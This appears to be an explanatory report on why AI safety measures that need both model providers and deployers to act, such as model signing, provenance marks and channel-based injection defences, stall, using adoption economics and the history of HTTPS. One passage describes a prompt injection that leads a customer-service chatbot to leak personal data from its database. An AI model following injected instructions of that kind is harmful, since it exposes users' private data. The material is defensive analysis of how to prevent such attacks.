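# Adoption of AI safety measures that require providers and deployers to change together

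## What makes a safety measure depend on both provider and deployer

Most AI products reach the public through more than one organisation. One company trains a model, another builds it into a product, and often a third hosts the model or distributes copies of it. Any one of these companies can implement some safety measures alone, but other measures protect nobody until two of them have acted. For example, a developer can sign its model files so that a swapped file can be detected, but the signature stops no attack unless whoever loads the files checks it. Such a measure can work well in every technical test and still go unused for years, because each party has little reason to act before the other does.

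### The chain from provider to end user

The ride-hailing company Lyft's support assistant is an ordinary example. When a driver reports missing earnings, the assistant tries to resolve the problem, with access to the driver's recent rides and payment history. According to Lyft (2025), the assistant runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, which it accesses through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

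Anthropic is the provider here, the organisation that develops a model and releases it as a hosted service or as downloadable weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). Lyft is the deployer, the organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. Amazon is an intermediary, a party whose software or service both the provider and the deployer use. Model repositories, software libraries and browsers can also be intermediaries. The drivers and riders are the end users.

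Only Anthropic can retrain Claude. Lyft calls the model through a service that Amazon controls. Lyft decides which of its records the assistant may read, which actions it may take, and when a person takes over. According to Anthropic's announcement, the assistant passes complex cases to human specialists. A driver can do little more than doubt an answer and complain about it.

Knowledge is also split between providers and deployers, and no one in the chain has all of it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how anyone will use them, while the businesses that use the models know the use but may never learn of the failure modes.

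The EU's AI Act applies the terms "provider" and "deployer" to different parts of the chain than this report does. It distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises as those who use an AI system under their authority. A European firm that built and ran an assistant as Lyft does would probably be both a system provider and a deployer. This report uses only two categories because they are enough to work out who has to act before a measure protects anyone.

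### The removal test

A two-sided measure is a safety measure whose main benefit appears only when both the provider and the deployer, or whoever fills the deployer's role, have adopted it. One can test whether a measure is two-sided by imagining it fully in place, then removing one party's adoption at a time and seeing how much protection remains.

Take a model that its provider has trained to refuse certain requests, a technique that appears among the examples of safety mitigation in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with fraud, Claude refuses inside Lyft's assistant whether or not anyone at Lyft has thought about fraud. Nothing disappears when the deployer does nothing. (A deployer that holds downloaded weights could train the refusal out again. That is sabotage, though, and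 the test concerns parties that merely fail to act.)

Human review of outputs, by contrast, depends mostly on the deployer. Lyft can require a person to approve the assistant's refunds without asking Anthropic for anything. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will start to rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. Better information from the provider about typical errors would help somewhat, but most of the remedy is training and sensible procedures, which the deployer controls.

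A signature proves where model files came from only if the provider signs them and the recipient checks the signature. The provider computes a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes, and signs it with a secret key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the recipient must then compute the hash of the files that arrived and verify the signature against it. Without the provider's signature, the recipient has nothing to verify, and if the recipient skips this check, a tampered file loads just as a genuine one would.

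Model signing is an example of a measure that has been only half adopted. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but whoever runs a model has to check the signature manually at download. In Kliukovkin's benchmark, checking the files in a separate pass after download added up to 53% to delivery time, while hashing them during the download added less than 0.1%. These figures should be replicated independently, because Kliukovkin contributes to the serving platform and is arguing for a design still under review there. Even so, computing time alone is unlikely to explain the absence of automatic checks.

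A deployer can get part of a signature's benefit alone by recording the hash of the first copy it receives and rejecting any later copy that differs. This practice, called digest pinning, catches later corruption or substitution, but it cannot establish that the first copy came from the provider. The result of the test therefore depends on which benefit is meant, since proof of origin requires both the provider and the deployer.

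The signed file is often not the file people run. Many users of downloadable models run a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines, and a third party has usually made the conversion. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, a large public platform for sharing models. None met the paper's standard for disclosing enough about the conversion for an outsider to rebuild the copy bit for bit, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment. After supplying the missing settings themselves, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight test files from four repositories on ordinary x86 processors, so verification is possible. But even when the provider signs and the deployer checks, there is still a gap between the signed file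 and the quantized copy, which only the converter can close by publishing its inputs.

### When one adopter already gets something

Many measures fall between these extremes. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes an injection that makes a customer-service chatbot leak personal data from a connected database. It holds the model's provider responsible for how easily the model follows injected instructions, and the cloud platform responsible for keeping its customers' processes separate. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and limiting database access, and the organisation that runs the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it can access. Each of these controls helps even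 when the others are missing.

A small calculation separates such layers from a two-sided measure. Let P₁₁ be the share of attacks that the measure stops when both parties have adopted it, P₁₀ the share it stops with the provider alone, and P₀₁ the share with the deployer alone. The joint share is

J = (P₁₁ − max(P₁₀, P₀₁)) / P₁₁

which is the fraction of the protection that disappears whichever party drops out. For a trained refusal J is 0. For proof of origin by signature it is 1. "Main benefit" can then mean that J exceeds one half.

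As a made-up example, suppose the provider's training stops 50% of injections, the deployer's input filter stops 40%, and the two work independently. Then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of injections get past both, so together they stop 70%, and J is 20/70, or about 0.29. J is always below one half when the layers are independent. If the stronger layer stops a share a of injections and the weaker a share b ≤ a, then J = b(1 − a)/(a + b(1 − a)). This is largest when b = a, where it equals (1 − a)/(2 − a), which is less than one half because a is positive.

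In another design, the provider trains the model to ignore instructions in any text that arrives through a separate channel for outside documents, and the deployer has to send outside documents through that channel. The training gives almost no protection if an application pastes a web page in with the user's own message, and using the channel gives almost none if the model lacks this training. If each change alone stops 10% of attacks and both together stop 70%, J is about 0.86. Both designs are called prompt-injection defences, but only the one with the channel is two-sided. "Two-sided" therefore has to describe the particular mechanism, and applying the label is partly a judgment call where nobody has measured protection with each change alone and with both together.

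### A social platform as the second party

Some measures depend on the provider and a party other than a deployer, such as a social platform. A provenance mark is signed metadata, a watermark or a label that shows where a piece of media came from. Suppose the provider of an image generator attaches one to every picture, and a user posts a picture on a social platform. People who see it there might mistake it for a photograph. They learn its origin only if the platform preserves the mark when it processes the picture, reads the mark and displays a notice.

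The platform is not a deployer under the AI Act merely because it shows the picture. It did not use the image generator, and it may have no contact with the company that made it. Yet the removal test gives much the same answer as for the signature. The platform has no mark to read unless the provider adds one, and if the platform doesn't read it, the mark helps only the few viewers who obtain the original file and run a checking tool on it.

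The incentives match too. The platform pays for software that reads marks, and it benefits more from that software when more of the media it receives is marked. The provider gets more from paying for marking when more viewers see a label. The analysis depends only on each party's return rising with the other's adoption, so a platform can take the deployer's role.

Legal status and commercial ties still affect what can get the second party to act. Lyft is a customer, so the companies upstream of it can write a requirement into a contract or change what the service accepts. The provider of an image generator has no such leverage over a platform that merely receives the generator's images, and a law that binds only deployers would not cover the platform.

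### Races between laboratories, and divided responsibility

The best-known coordination problem in AI safety is between competing laboratories, not between providers and deployers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that would like a slower pace, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who fear that a laboratory that slows down alone will fall behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both held back. A laboratory that learns a rival has slowed down therefore has no reason to slow down too, and may have a reason to hurry.

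With a two-sided measure, unlike in a race, each party has more reason to adopt when it learns that the other has. A provider that learns that its deployers check signatures, for example, has more reason to sign. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, note the same dependence in secure internet protocols, which may bring an adopter almost no benefit until others adopt them too. An agreement to slow a race needs policing for as long as a party can gain by cheating, whereas a two-sided measure may need only an initial push to get both parties to adopt it.

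Coordination between rival laboratories differs less sharply from coordination between providers and deployers than the textbook contrast suggests. Some laboratory staff who call for a coordinated slowdown would perhaps gladly hold back if they could be sure that the others would too, which is closer to each side waiting for the other than to a prisoner's dilemma. But rival laboratories would still be making the same sacrifice while competing for the same customers, whereas a provider and a deployer contribute different halves of one mechanism and usually do business with each other. The two problems can also occur together, as when a provider holds back a safeguard that makes its model harder to build on, for fear that deployers will go to a competitor without one.

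Divided responsibility is easier to confuse with the two-sided problem because it involves the same parties. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS patches the infrastructure, and its customers patch the operating systems and applications they run on it. A customer that neglects its patches endangers its own systems, but AWS's patches still protect the infrastructure. CoSAI wants "exactly one accountable party per component", and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would assign each task to the parties with the information and ability to do it.

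Schemes that divide responsibilities between parties are useful, and they can correctly assign both halves of a two-sided measure. For example, CoSAI lists cryptographic signatures under the model supply chain and makes whoever serves the models responsible for their integrity at loading. But assigning responsibilities does not give either party a reason to do its half while the other half is missing.

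*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) treats safety as the sum of two parties' efforts, so the second can make up for what the first left undone. The maker of a general-purpose model brings its safety to a level β₀, and a specialist who adapts it for one field can then raise the level to β₁, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase. A weak safety floor on specialists alone can therefore lower the final level of safety in this formal model, because the maker invests less, knowing that the specialist must reach the floor anyway. By contrast, a deployer cannot make up for a missing provider signature, however carefully it checks.

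### Four AI cases

The same dependence appears in four areas of current AI practice. Model weights still circulate in formats built on pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. A safer format brings its full benefit only when publishers switch to it and loading software stops accepting the old one by default. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found developers calling for each change separately: one project's users advised moving to the safetensors format, and a proposal in a widely used library would put pickle behind an explicit setting. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that the protections in loading software are often optional. Providers also offer safeguards, such as filters for harmful content, that do nothing in an application until its developer connects them. AI agents that act on outside services need credentials that show who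 authorised them, and the services have to require those credentials and enforce their limits. Provenance marks on AI-generated media need a generator that attaches them and a platform, browser or other viewer that shows them.

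## Why neither side adopts first

In all those four areas, providers and deployers could each gain from a change that neither has much reason to make alone. Engineers had the same problem when they tried to add security to internet protocols that millions of people already used. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes this problem with a short model that needs only small changes to fit AI.

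### The missing first adopter

Suppose each user in a group can adopt a security technology. User i has a fixed cost cᵢ of adopting it and receives a benefit bᵢ(A), where A is the set of users who have adopted, including i. The benefit can grow as others adopt but never shrinks. Formally, if a set B contains everyone in A, then bᵢ(B) ≥ bᵢ(A). When a technology becomes more valuable to each adopter as others adopt it, economists call this a network effect.

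Each user can see who has adopted so far, and adopts as soon as the benefit available at that moment exceeds the cost. Ozment and Schechter also assume that adoption takes no time and that latecomers pay no penalty, so nobody has a reason to move early. A group of n users will then end up with the technology only if one can line them up as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ so that

bᵢ(Aᵢ) > cᵢ for every i from 1 to n,

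where Aᵢ is the set of the first i users in the line. In words, every newcomer has to come out ahead on the day it joins, counting only itself and the users in front of it.

This condition is hard for the first user in the line to meet, because u₁ adopts alone and b₁({u₁}) must exceed c₁. A two-sided measure gives a lone adopter little or no benefit. If that benefit is less than the cost for every user, no line can begin, however large the benefits would be further along. Suppose a thousand firms would each gain 100 from a measure once all of them used it, and each would pay 1 to adopt it. If a lone adopter gains nothing, no firm adopts and each forgoes a net gain of 99. This is an example of a stall, a state in which neither side adopts because the other has not, although both would gain if both did.

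### A provider and a deployer in numbers

Ozment and Schechter treat all users as one group. Providers and deployers contribute different things, so each needs its own analysis. The example below uses hypothetical numbers.

Let x be the share of the market held by providers that have adopted the measure, and y the share of deployers that have adopted it. A provider gains 10y from adopting and pays 4. A deployer gains 5x and pays 3. There are many providers and many deployers, so one firm's decision barely changes x or y.

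A provider gains from adopting when 10y > 4, which means y > 0.4. A deployer gains from adopting when 5x > 3, which means x > 0.6. These values are the tipping points; when the share of adopters on one side is above its tipping point, the other side gains from adopting without further pressure.

No adoption and full adoption are both stable states. When nobody has adopted, a provider that goes first gives up 4 and a deployer that goes first gives up 3, and neither gets anything back. When everybody has adopted, each provider is 6 ahead and each deployer is 2 ahead. If a fifth of deployers adopt on principle, a provider would still gain only 2 for the 4 it gives up, so it stays out. If a fifth of deployers drop out after everyone has adopted, a provider still gains 8 for its 4, so it has no reason to follow them. We therefore can't tell from the payoffs alone which state a market will be in,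 because that depends on where it started and what has influenced it since.

Pushing one side past its tipping point is enough. Once adopting providers hold more than 60% of the market, deployers adopt, y rises to 1, and the remaining providers follow. This assumes that the early providers keep the measure while they are still making a loss on it. They will if the cost of 4 is a one-off engineering expense, but if they have to pay it every year, they may drop the measure before deployers adopt.

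Real firms differ, which makes the tipping points less sharp but doesn't remove them. Suppose the deployers' costs are spread evenly between 1 and 5, and the providers' costs between 2 and 6, so the averages are still 3 and 4. Adoption by nobody and adoption by everybody are both still stable. There is a balance point between them, where providers with about 53% of the market and about 41% of deployers have adopted. If adoption on both sides is slightly above that point, it keeps rising without further help, and if it is slightly below, it keeps falling.

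Ten Kate and Niels (2024) generalize this result in *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms*. They measure each side's response as the percentage rise in its adoption when the other side's adoption rises by 1%, and they show that a critical mass exists only where the product of the two responses exceeds 1. At the balance point in the example, 1% more deployers would bring in about 1.9% more providers, and those would bring in about 3.1% more deployers, so the product is about 3.1. Each side's adoption has to encourage the other's, so an advertising-funded website has no critical mass in this sense, since advertisers want more readers but readers don't want more advertisements.

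### Four changes to the example

In this example, deployers are again identical, with a cost of 3, but providers differ in size. If only a provider with half the market adopts, deployers would gain 2.5 from adopting, which is less than their cost, so no one else adopts. If a second provider with 20% of the market also adopts, deployers gain 3.5 and adopt, and then the remaining providers do too. The two firms can therefore start adoption together, though neither could alone, and they need to agree only with each other, not with the whole industry. But each incurs its cost of 4 before any deployer has adopted, so they have to look further ahead than the users in Ozment and Schechter's model do.

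Suppose deployers receive a benefit of 3.5 from the measure whatever providers do, perhaps because the same software also catches corrupted downloads. A deployer's gain is then 3.5 + 5x, which exceeds 3 even when no provider has adopted. Once deployers adopt, each provider gains 10 at a cost of 4, so providers adopt too, without any agreement between the two sides. Providers also adopt if only half of deployers receive this private benefit, because y then reaches 0.5 and each provider gains 5. If only 30% of deployers receive it, each provider would gain 3, which is less than the cost, so providers don't adopt and no further deployers do either.

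But the private benefit has to come from the measure itself. Digest pinning benefits a deployer immediately, but a deployer that only compares hashes still has no software to verify signatures, so its provider has no new reason to sign.

Finally, suppose that a deployer keeps only 2x of the benefit and the other 3x goes to the public, such as people a forged image would have deceived. Even when every provider has adopted, a deployer gains only 2 from adopting, which is less than the cost of 3. Deployers therefore never adopt, so providers don't either, and this is now the only stable state. Yet if every provider adopted, each deployer's adoption would create a total benefit of 5 at a cost of 3, not counting any gain to providers.

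### When assurance is enough and when someone has to pay

An outside observer would see the same non-adoption in the original example and in this last variation, but the remedies differ. In the original example, every firm would sign a promise to adopt if enough others did, because a provider would gain 6 and a deployer 2. No firm would have to pay another, and a firm that broke its promise while the others kept theirs would only lose. This is a coordination failure, which assurance about what others will do can solve.

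When most of the benefit goes to the public, a deployer would refuse to sign even if someone guaranteed that every provider would adopt, because adopting would still leave it worse off. The obstacle here is an external benefit, one that goes to people who neither pay for the measure nor decide on it. Deployers will adopt only if someone pays each of them more than 1, or if a law requires them to adopt and sets a penalty of more than 1 for refusing.

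*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on network effects and switching costs, similarly distinguishes two problems. The first is the chicken-and-egg problem, which arises even among identical adopters. Better coordination may solve it, but small subsidies often do not help. The second arises because each new adopter also benefits others. Small, well-aimed subsidies can typically help with this problem, but voluntary joint action without side payments cannot.

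The two problems can also occur together. If someone pays each deployer 1.5 in the external-benefit case, the deployer's own share of the cost falls to 1.5, and it adopts once 2x exceeds 1.5, when providers with more than 75% of the market have adopted. Universal adoption is then stable, but so is universal waiting, and moving from waiting to adoption still requires assurance that the other side will adopt. Deployers would adopt before any provider did only if they were paid more than 3. Many AI safety measures probably face both problems, because much of the harm they prevent would fall on people who are neither providers nor deployers.

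A small subsidy can also have a disproportionate effect on a coordination failure. In the original example, paying each deployer 1 would lower the deployers' tipping point from 0.6 to 0.4, so the provider with half the market could start the sequence by itself. The subsidy alone would not persuade any deployer to adopt before a provider did, because adopting would still cost the deployer 2 and bring no benefit.

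Deciding who should pay is harder. Ozment and Schechter call adopters whose costs exceed their benefits losers, even where their adoption raises total welfare. The winners could compensate them, but the winners' gains are often spread across many users, which makes the money hard to collect. A mandate avoids the need to collect it, but whoever imposes the mandate must either fund compliance or face resistance from the losers. In the external-benefit example, each provider would have a net gain of 6 and each deployer a net loss of 1, so a provider could compensate at most six deployers. If there are more than six deployers per provider, some of the money has to come from the public that benefits.

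### What each side expects of the other

The users in Ozment and Schechter's model consider only the current benefit of adopting. Firms can look ahead, so a provider may accept a loss now if it expects deployers to follow. This weakens the conclusion that no one will adopt first.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that the benefits of a common standard cannot trap an industry in an inferior one if firms have the same preferences and complete information. Suppose one provider and one deployer from the example know each other's gains and costs. If the provider adopts first, at a cost of 4, the deployer can then gain 5 at a cost of 3, so it adopts too, and the provider ends up 6 ahead. The provider can foresee this, so it adopts first.

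With many firms the reasoning becomes fragile, because each firm has to trust that every later one will reason the same way. Farrell and Klemperer regard such long chains of reasoning as unreliable in practice, and add that a first mover that would lose heavily if the chain broke should not count on it holding.

Incomplete information can make adoption stall again, even with only two firms, an outcome that Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Suppose the provider does not know the deployer's costs and thinks there is a probability p that the deployer will follow. If the provider goes first, it gains 6 if the deployer follows and loses 4 if it doesn't, so it adopts only if 6p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.4. A deployer going first would gain 2 or lose 3, so it needs to be more than 60% sure that the provider will follow. If the provider puts its chance at 30% and the deployer puts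 its own at 50%, both wait, although each would have followed the other. These thresholds are the same numbers as the tipping points, but here they refer to a firm's confidence in one partner rather than the share of many partners that adopt.

According to Farrell and Klemperer, Farrell and Saloner showed that talking may not help when firms lack information about each other's preferences. A deployer can say that it intends to check signatures without spending anything on checking them, so the provider may learn little from the statement.

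Expecting a rival technology can delay adoption, just as doubting a partner can. Farrell and Klemperer cite Dranove and Gandal, who found that the announcement of a competing format, DIVX, delayed the adoption of DVDs before anyone could buy DIVX. A deployer that thinks a better signing scheme is coming has a similar reason to wait.

Adoption can also stall even after everyone on one side has adopted the measure, if they have adopted incompatible versions. Suppose all providers sign their models, but half use one format and half use another. For a deployer that can check only one format, x is 0.5 and the gain is 2.5, which is too little to justify checking either. Checking both would raise the gain to 5, so it would be worthwhile if the second format added less than 2 to the cost.

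Farrell and Klemperer call this splintering. They repeat an account by the economist Jeffrey Rohlfs of how incompatible fax systems, first invented in 1843, made little headway until a common standard emerged in the late 1970s. Splintering is surely not the only reason for such a long delay. Agreeing on a standard also takes time, above all when firms have a stake in the choice. In data from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises most internet protocols, Simcoe found longer delays when there were more patents or more commercial participants.

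Some economists doubt that such traps last. Liebowitz and Margolis, as cited by Farrell and Klemperer, argue that when everyone agrees on the best outcome, that outcome is stable too, and that side payments, communication and sequential moves all favour it. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because researchers can seldom measure directly whether the market ended up in the better state. This is a reason for caution in diagnosing a trap when nobody uses an AI safety measure. Firms may be waiting for each other, or the measure may cost more than it is worth to everyone, and a count of adopters cannot separate the two. It would be more informative to learn whether firms would adopt the measure if they were sure that the others would.

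### Large firms and intermediaries

A big firm can adopt without trusting that many others will follow, because its own adoption changes whether adopting is worthwhile for them. In the example, a single provider with 70% of the market could adopt alone, knowing that every deployer would then gain 3.5 for a cost of 3. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that markets with at least one highly concentrated layer are less likely to fall into pure coordination traps. They cite, among other evidence, Saloner and Shepard's finding that banks with more branches tended to install cash machines sooner. A large bank could create a useful network from its own branches.

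Market share is a crude measure of a provider's influence, however. The example assumes that a deployer's benefit depends only on the fraction of the market that has adopted, not on which providers those are. Ozment and Schechter make the same simplification in part of their analysis. The assumption suits a company that downloads models from dozens of publishers, or a social platform that receives pictures from every generator on the market. It is a poor fit for Lyft's support assistant, which runs on Claude and gains nothing when other providers adopt. For a deployer with one supplier, x is in effect either 0 or 1, depending on whether that supplier has adopted, so even a small provider can lead its own customers to adopt by adopting first.

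Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Goolsbee and Klenow that suggests network effects in the adoption of home computers were local. If the same is true of AI, stalls in adoption should be easiest to overcome where a deployer buys from one provider under contract, and hardest where it receives files or media from many sources it has no dealings with.

A contract also gives the two firms a place to bargain. According to the Coase theorem, parties with clear property rights, full information and no transaction costs will negotiate an efficient outcome. Under those conditions, a provider that gained a lot from its deployers' adoption would pay them to adopt. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) explains why real bargaining often falls short. When neither party knows how much the other stands to gain, each may hold out for too much. The payments may also be too small to be worth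 collecting, as when a website would have to charge each of millions of visitors a tiny amount for downloads. Someone who downloads model weights from a public repository usually has nobody to bargain with.

An intermediary can sometimes get both sides to adopt by charging them differently. Rochet and Tirole define a two-sided market as one in which the volume of transactions depends on how a platform divides its total charge between the two sides, as well as on the total. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) includes the example of video-game console makers, which earn their money from game developers and treat players as a loss leader.

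The same arrangement would work in the numerical example. Suppose there is one deployer for each provider, so that each pair's costs total 7. An intermediary pays each deployer slightly more than its cost of 3 and recovers the money from providers when they adopt. Deployers then adopt at once, and providers follow because each gains 10 by spending slightly more than 7. The combined cost of adoption is unchanged, but providers now bear all of it.

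An intermediary may not do this, because it has to pay first and trust that the providers will come. A console maker also earns a royalty on every game sold, while a model repository may earn nothing extra when its users start to check signatures. Competition among intermediaries does not guarantee a good result either. In *Chicken & Egg*, Caillaud and Jullien (2003) modelled intermediaries that compete on price and can charge different users different amounts, and found both efficient and inefficient market structures.

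### Switching costs and the price of delay

In the example, a firm that hasn't adopted has nothing, but real deployers usually have something that already works, such as an unsigned model that loads or an agent that connects without credentials. A safer version therefore has to beat a working alternative that everyone else supports. Adopting it involves rewriting software and retraining staff, and an adopter that refuses the old version also loses contact with everyone who still uses it. Ozment and Schechter treat that loss in a separate analysis of authentication.

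Bucknall and colleagues suggest that firms may also anchor on the price of a familiar insecure version and refuse to pay extra for security, even where they would have paid the full price if no cheaper option had existed. In the example, a deployer may then act as if its cost were higher than 3.

Waiting is also more harmful than Ozment and Schechter assume. Bucknall and colleagues argue that security becomes more expensive to add as adoption of an insecure protocol grows, and use of AI protocols is growing fast. They cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI agents to outside tools, about 15 months after its launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts.

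Ozment and Schechter note that costs can also fall over time, because later adopters may be able to reuse what earlier ones have built. If the deployer's cost drops from 3 to 2, its tipping point drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If the cost rises to 4.5 while everyone waits, the tipping point rises to 0.9. If the cost rises above 5, no deployer would adopt even if every provider had, so assurance would no longer help, though it would have been enough at the start.

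## What has started adoption in earlier technologies

For about thirty years, engineers have tried to add security to internet technologies that people already used, with uneven results. Browsers now load almost all public web pages over an encrypted connection, but few holders of domain names sign the records that tell computers where to find their domains, although the standard for doing so appeared in 2005. The remedies tried in these cases change different parts of the adoption condition, bᵢ(Aᵢ) > cᵢ. Under this condition, a newcomer adopts once its benefit b, given the set A of adopters including itself, exceeds its cost c.

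### Seven ways to meet the condition

Ozment and Schechter describe six remedies. The most intrusive is a general mandate, under which everyone must adopt or pay a fine. Avoiding the fine adds the same amount to every user's benefit, b, however few others have adopted. If the first adopter gets nothing else from the technology, the fine has to exceed the cost of adopting, c.

A partial mandate raises b only for some users. It works if their adoption is enough to push total adoption past the tipping point. A government can impose a partial mandate without regulating the public, by requiring its own agencies and the firms that do business with them to use the technology.

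Bundling the security technology with something else that users want also raises b. This helps only if the addition's benefit exceeds its cost, and it helps most when the addition benefits the earliest adopters, who get the least from the security itself.

A subsidy lowers the cost of adoption. A government can reward each adopter, for instance with a tax break, or pay once for software that everybody can use. Shared software is probably the better choice when there are many small adopters, because nobody has to process a payment to each of them.

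Two other remedies enlarge A in a single step. An organisation with many users can switch them all at once and benefit from the new network immediately. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, for example. Independent firms can do the same by agreeing to adopt together, but someone then has to recruit the partners, draft the agreement and perhaps enforce it.

A seventh remedy, missing from Ozment and Schechter's list, is for an intermediary to change a default, which is what software does when its user makes no choice. Suppose a hosting company turns on encryption for every website it hosts. The company does most of the work, so its customers no longer compare b with the full cost c. Let k be the cost that still falls on a customer, such as repairing a few broken links, and let s be the trouble of turning encryption off. The customer keeps it as long as

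b + s > k.

Take a customer with b = 0, c = 3, k = 1 and s = 2. This customer would never have spent 3 to adopt, but it also won't spend 2 to avoid a cost of 1. A subsidy that cut the cost of adopting from 3 to 1 would have failed, because the customer would still have had to act and would have gained nothing.

### HTTPS under the card companies' rules

Browsers and websites exchange pages through a protocol called HTTP, which has no encryption, so anyone on the path between them can read or alter a page. The browser company Netscape introduced an encrypted form, HTTPS, in the mid-1990s. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to its cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers check them to confirm that they have reached the real site.

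Visa and Mastercard imposed a partial mandate by requiring online merchants to use HTTPS. Merchants complied, but few other sites adopted it. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. As late as 2014, Firefox loaded under 30% of web pages over HTTPS, according to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues.

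A partial mandate starts a chain of adoption only if the adopters it recruits make adoption more valuable to everyone else. A shop's HTTPS certificate protects the shop's customers but does almost nothing for a local newspaper's website. The newspaper didn't have to wait for its readers either, since their browsers could already open HTTPS pages. Adoption was therefore not stalled purely because each side was waiting for the other. Most website owners still found that the cost of HTTPS exceeded the benefit, much of which would have gone to their readers.

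Browser makers and websites also waited for each other to some extent. A browser that receives an unencrypted page can't tell whether an attacker has stripped out the encryption or the site never had any. When most sites were unencrypted, a browser that refused all such pages would have cut its users off from most of the web, but accepting them all meant losing much of the protection. Browser makers could not start refusing unencrypted pages until most websites had adopted HTTPS, and until browsers refused them, a website lost little by staying on HTTP.

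The price of certificates and the difficulty of installing them both discouraged websites from adopting HTTPS. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, in *Let's Encrypt*, report that five of the largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 for a basic one-year certificate in 2015. Another authority, StartCom, had given certificates away for non-commercial use since 2011 (it charged for cancelling them), yet browsers still loaded 55–70% of pages without encryption in 2015. In *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017) had 28 knowledgeable participants deploy HTTPS and concluded that the process was far too complex even for people who knew the field well. Administrators had to repeat much of it every year or so, and Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study which found that owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

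### Free certificates, defaults and warnings

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a non-profit organisation, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free. A program on the website's server automatically requests a certificate, proves that it controls the site's domain name, installs the certificate and later renews it. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage website operators to automate renewal.

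IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt's new certificates, so existing browsers accepted them from the start. It took until August 2018 for all the major browsers and operating systems to accept Let's Encrypt's own credentials. Without IdenTrust, websites and browser makers might have spent much of that time waiting for each other.

By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and the organisation behind it had spent about $3 million in the previous year. That is a small subsidy for such a large fall in c. But certificates are an imperfect measure of adoption. In *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues (2016) found that only 54% of the domains they checked, all of which had obtained a certificate in the first months, were using it. They also cite a Mozilla engineer's count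 in which 90.4% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates had never had a web certificate before, so most early demand did not come from customers leaving other authorities.

Page loads are closer to what users experience. Helme observed in *The encrypted web is coming* that the share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS had grown by around 1% every four months before the launch and by around 1% a month after it. For *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues repeatedly scanned nearly a million sites. The share that offered HTTPS at all rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017, and the share that sent every visitor to it rose from 5% to 10%. Among 100 of the most popular sites outside Google, the share that sent every visitor to HTTPS rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017.

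Large hosting companies also changed their defaults in the same period. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, credited a sizeable part of the growth in encryption to hosts such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace (Price, 2016). Owners of the hosted websites did not have to do anything. By some measures, more than half of page loads in Firefox and Chrome were encrypted by the end of 2016.

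The White House budget office added another partial mandate when it ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The scans by Felt and colleagues span that deadline, but they are weak evidence of the order's effect because federal sites are a small part of the whole web, which the scans cover. One also cannot credit the order with every federal site that switched, because CIO Dive, summarising the Electronic Frontier Foundation's report, attributed the 2016 moves by hosts and government sites to growing security threats.

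In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began to warn users who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. The warnings penalized websites that stayed with HTTP, because those sites now risked losing customers. At the time, 63% of page loads by Chrome users on Windows in the United States used HTTPS, by the strictest count. Two years later, Chrome's share was between 72% and 95%, depending on the platform.

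*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS use reached 95–99% around 2020 and has barely moved since. Much of the remaining non-HTTPS traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which it is hard to get a trusted certificate. On public sites alone, HTTPS use in 2025 was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

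HTTPS use varies widely by region. In early 2025, Firefox users in North America made 96.8% of their page loads over HTTPS, compared with 72.2% in a sample of ten of the least developed countries and 51.2% in Sudan.

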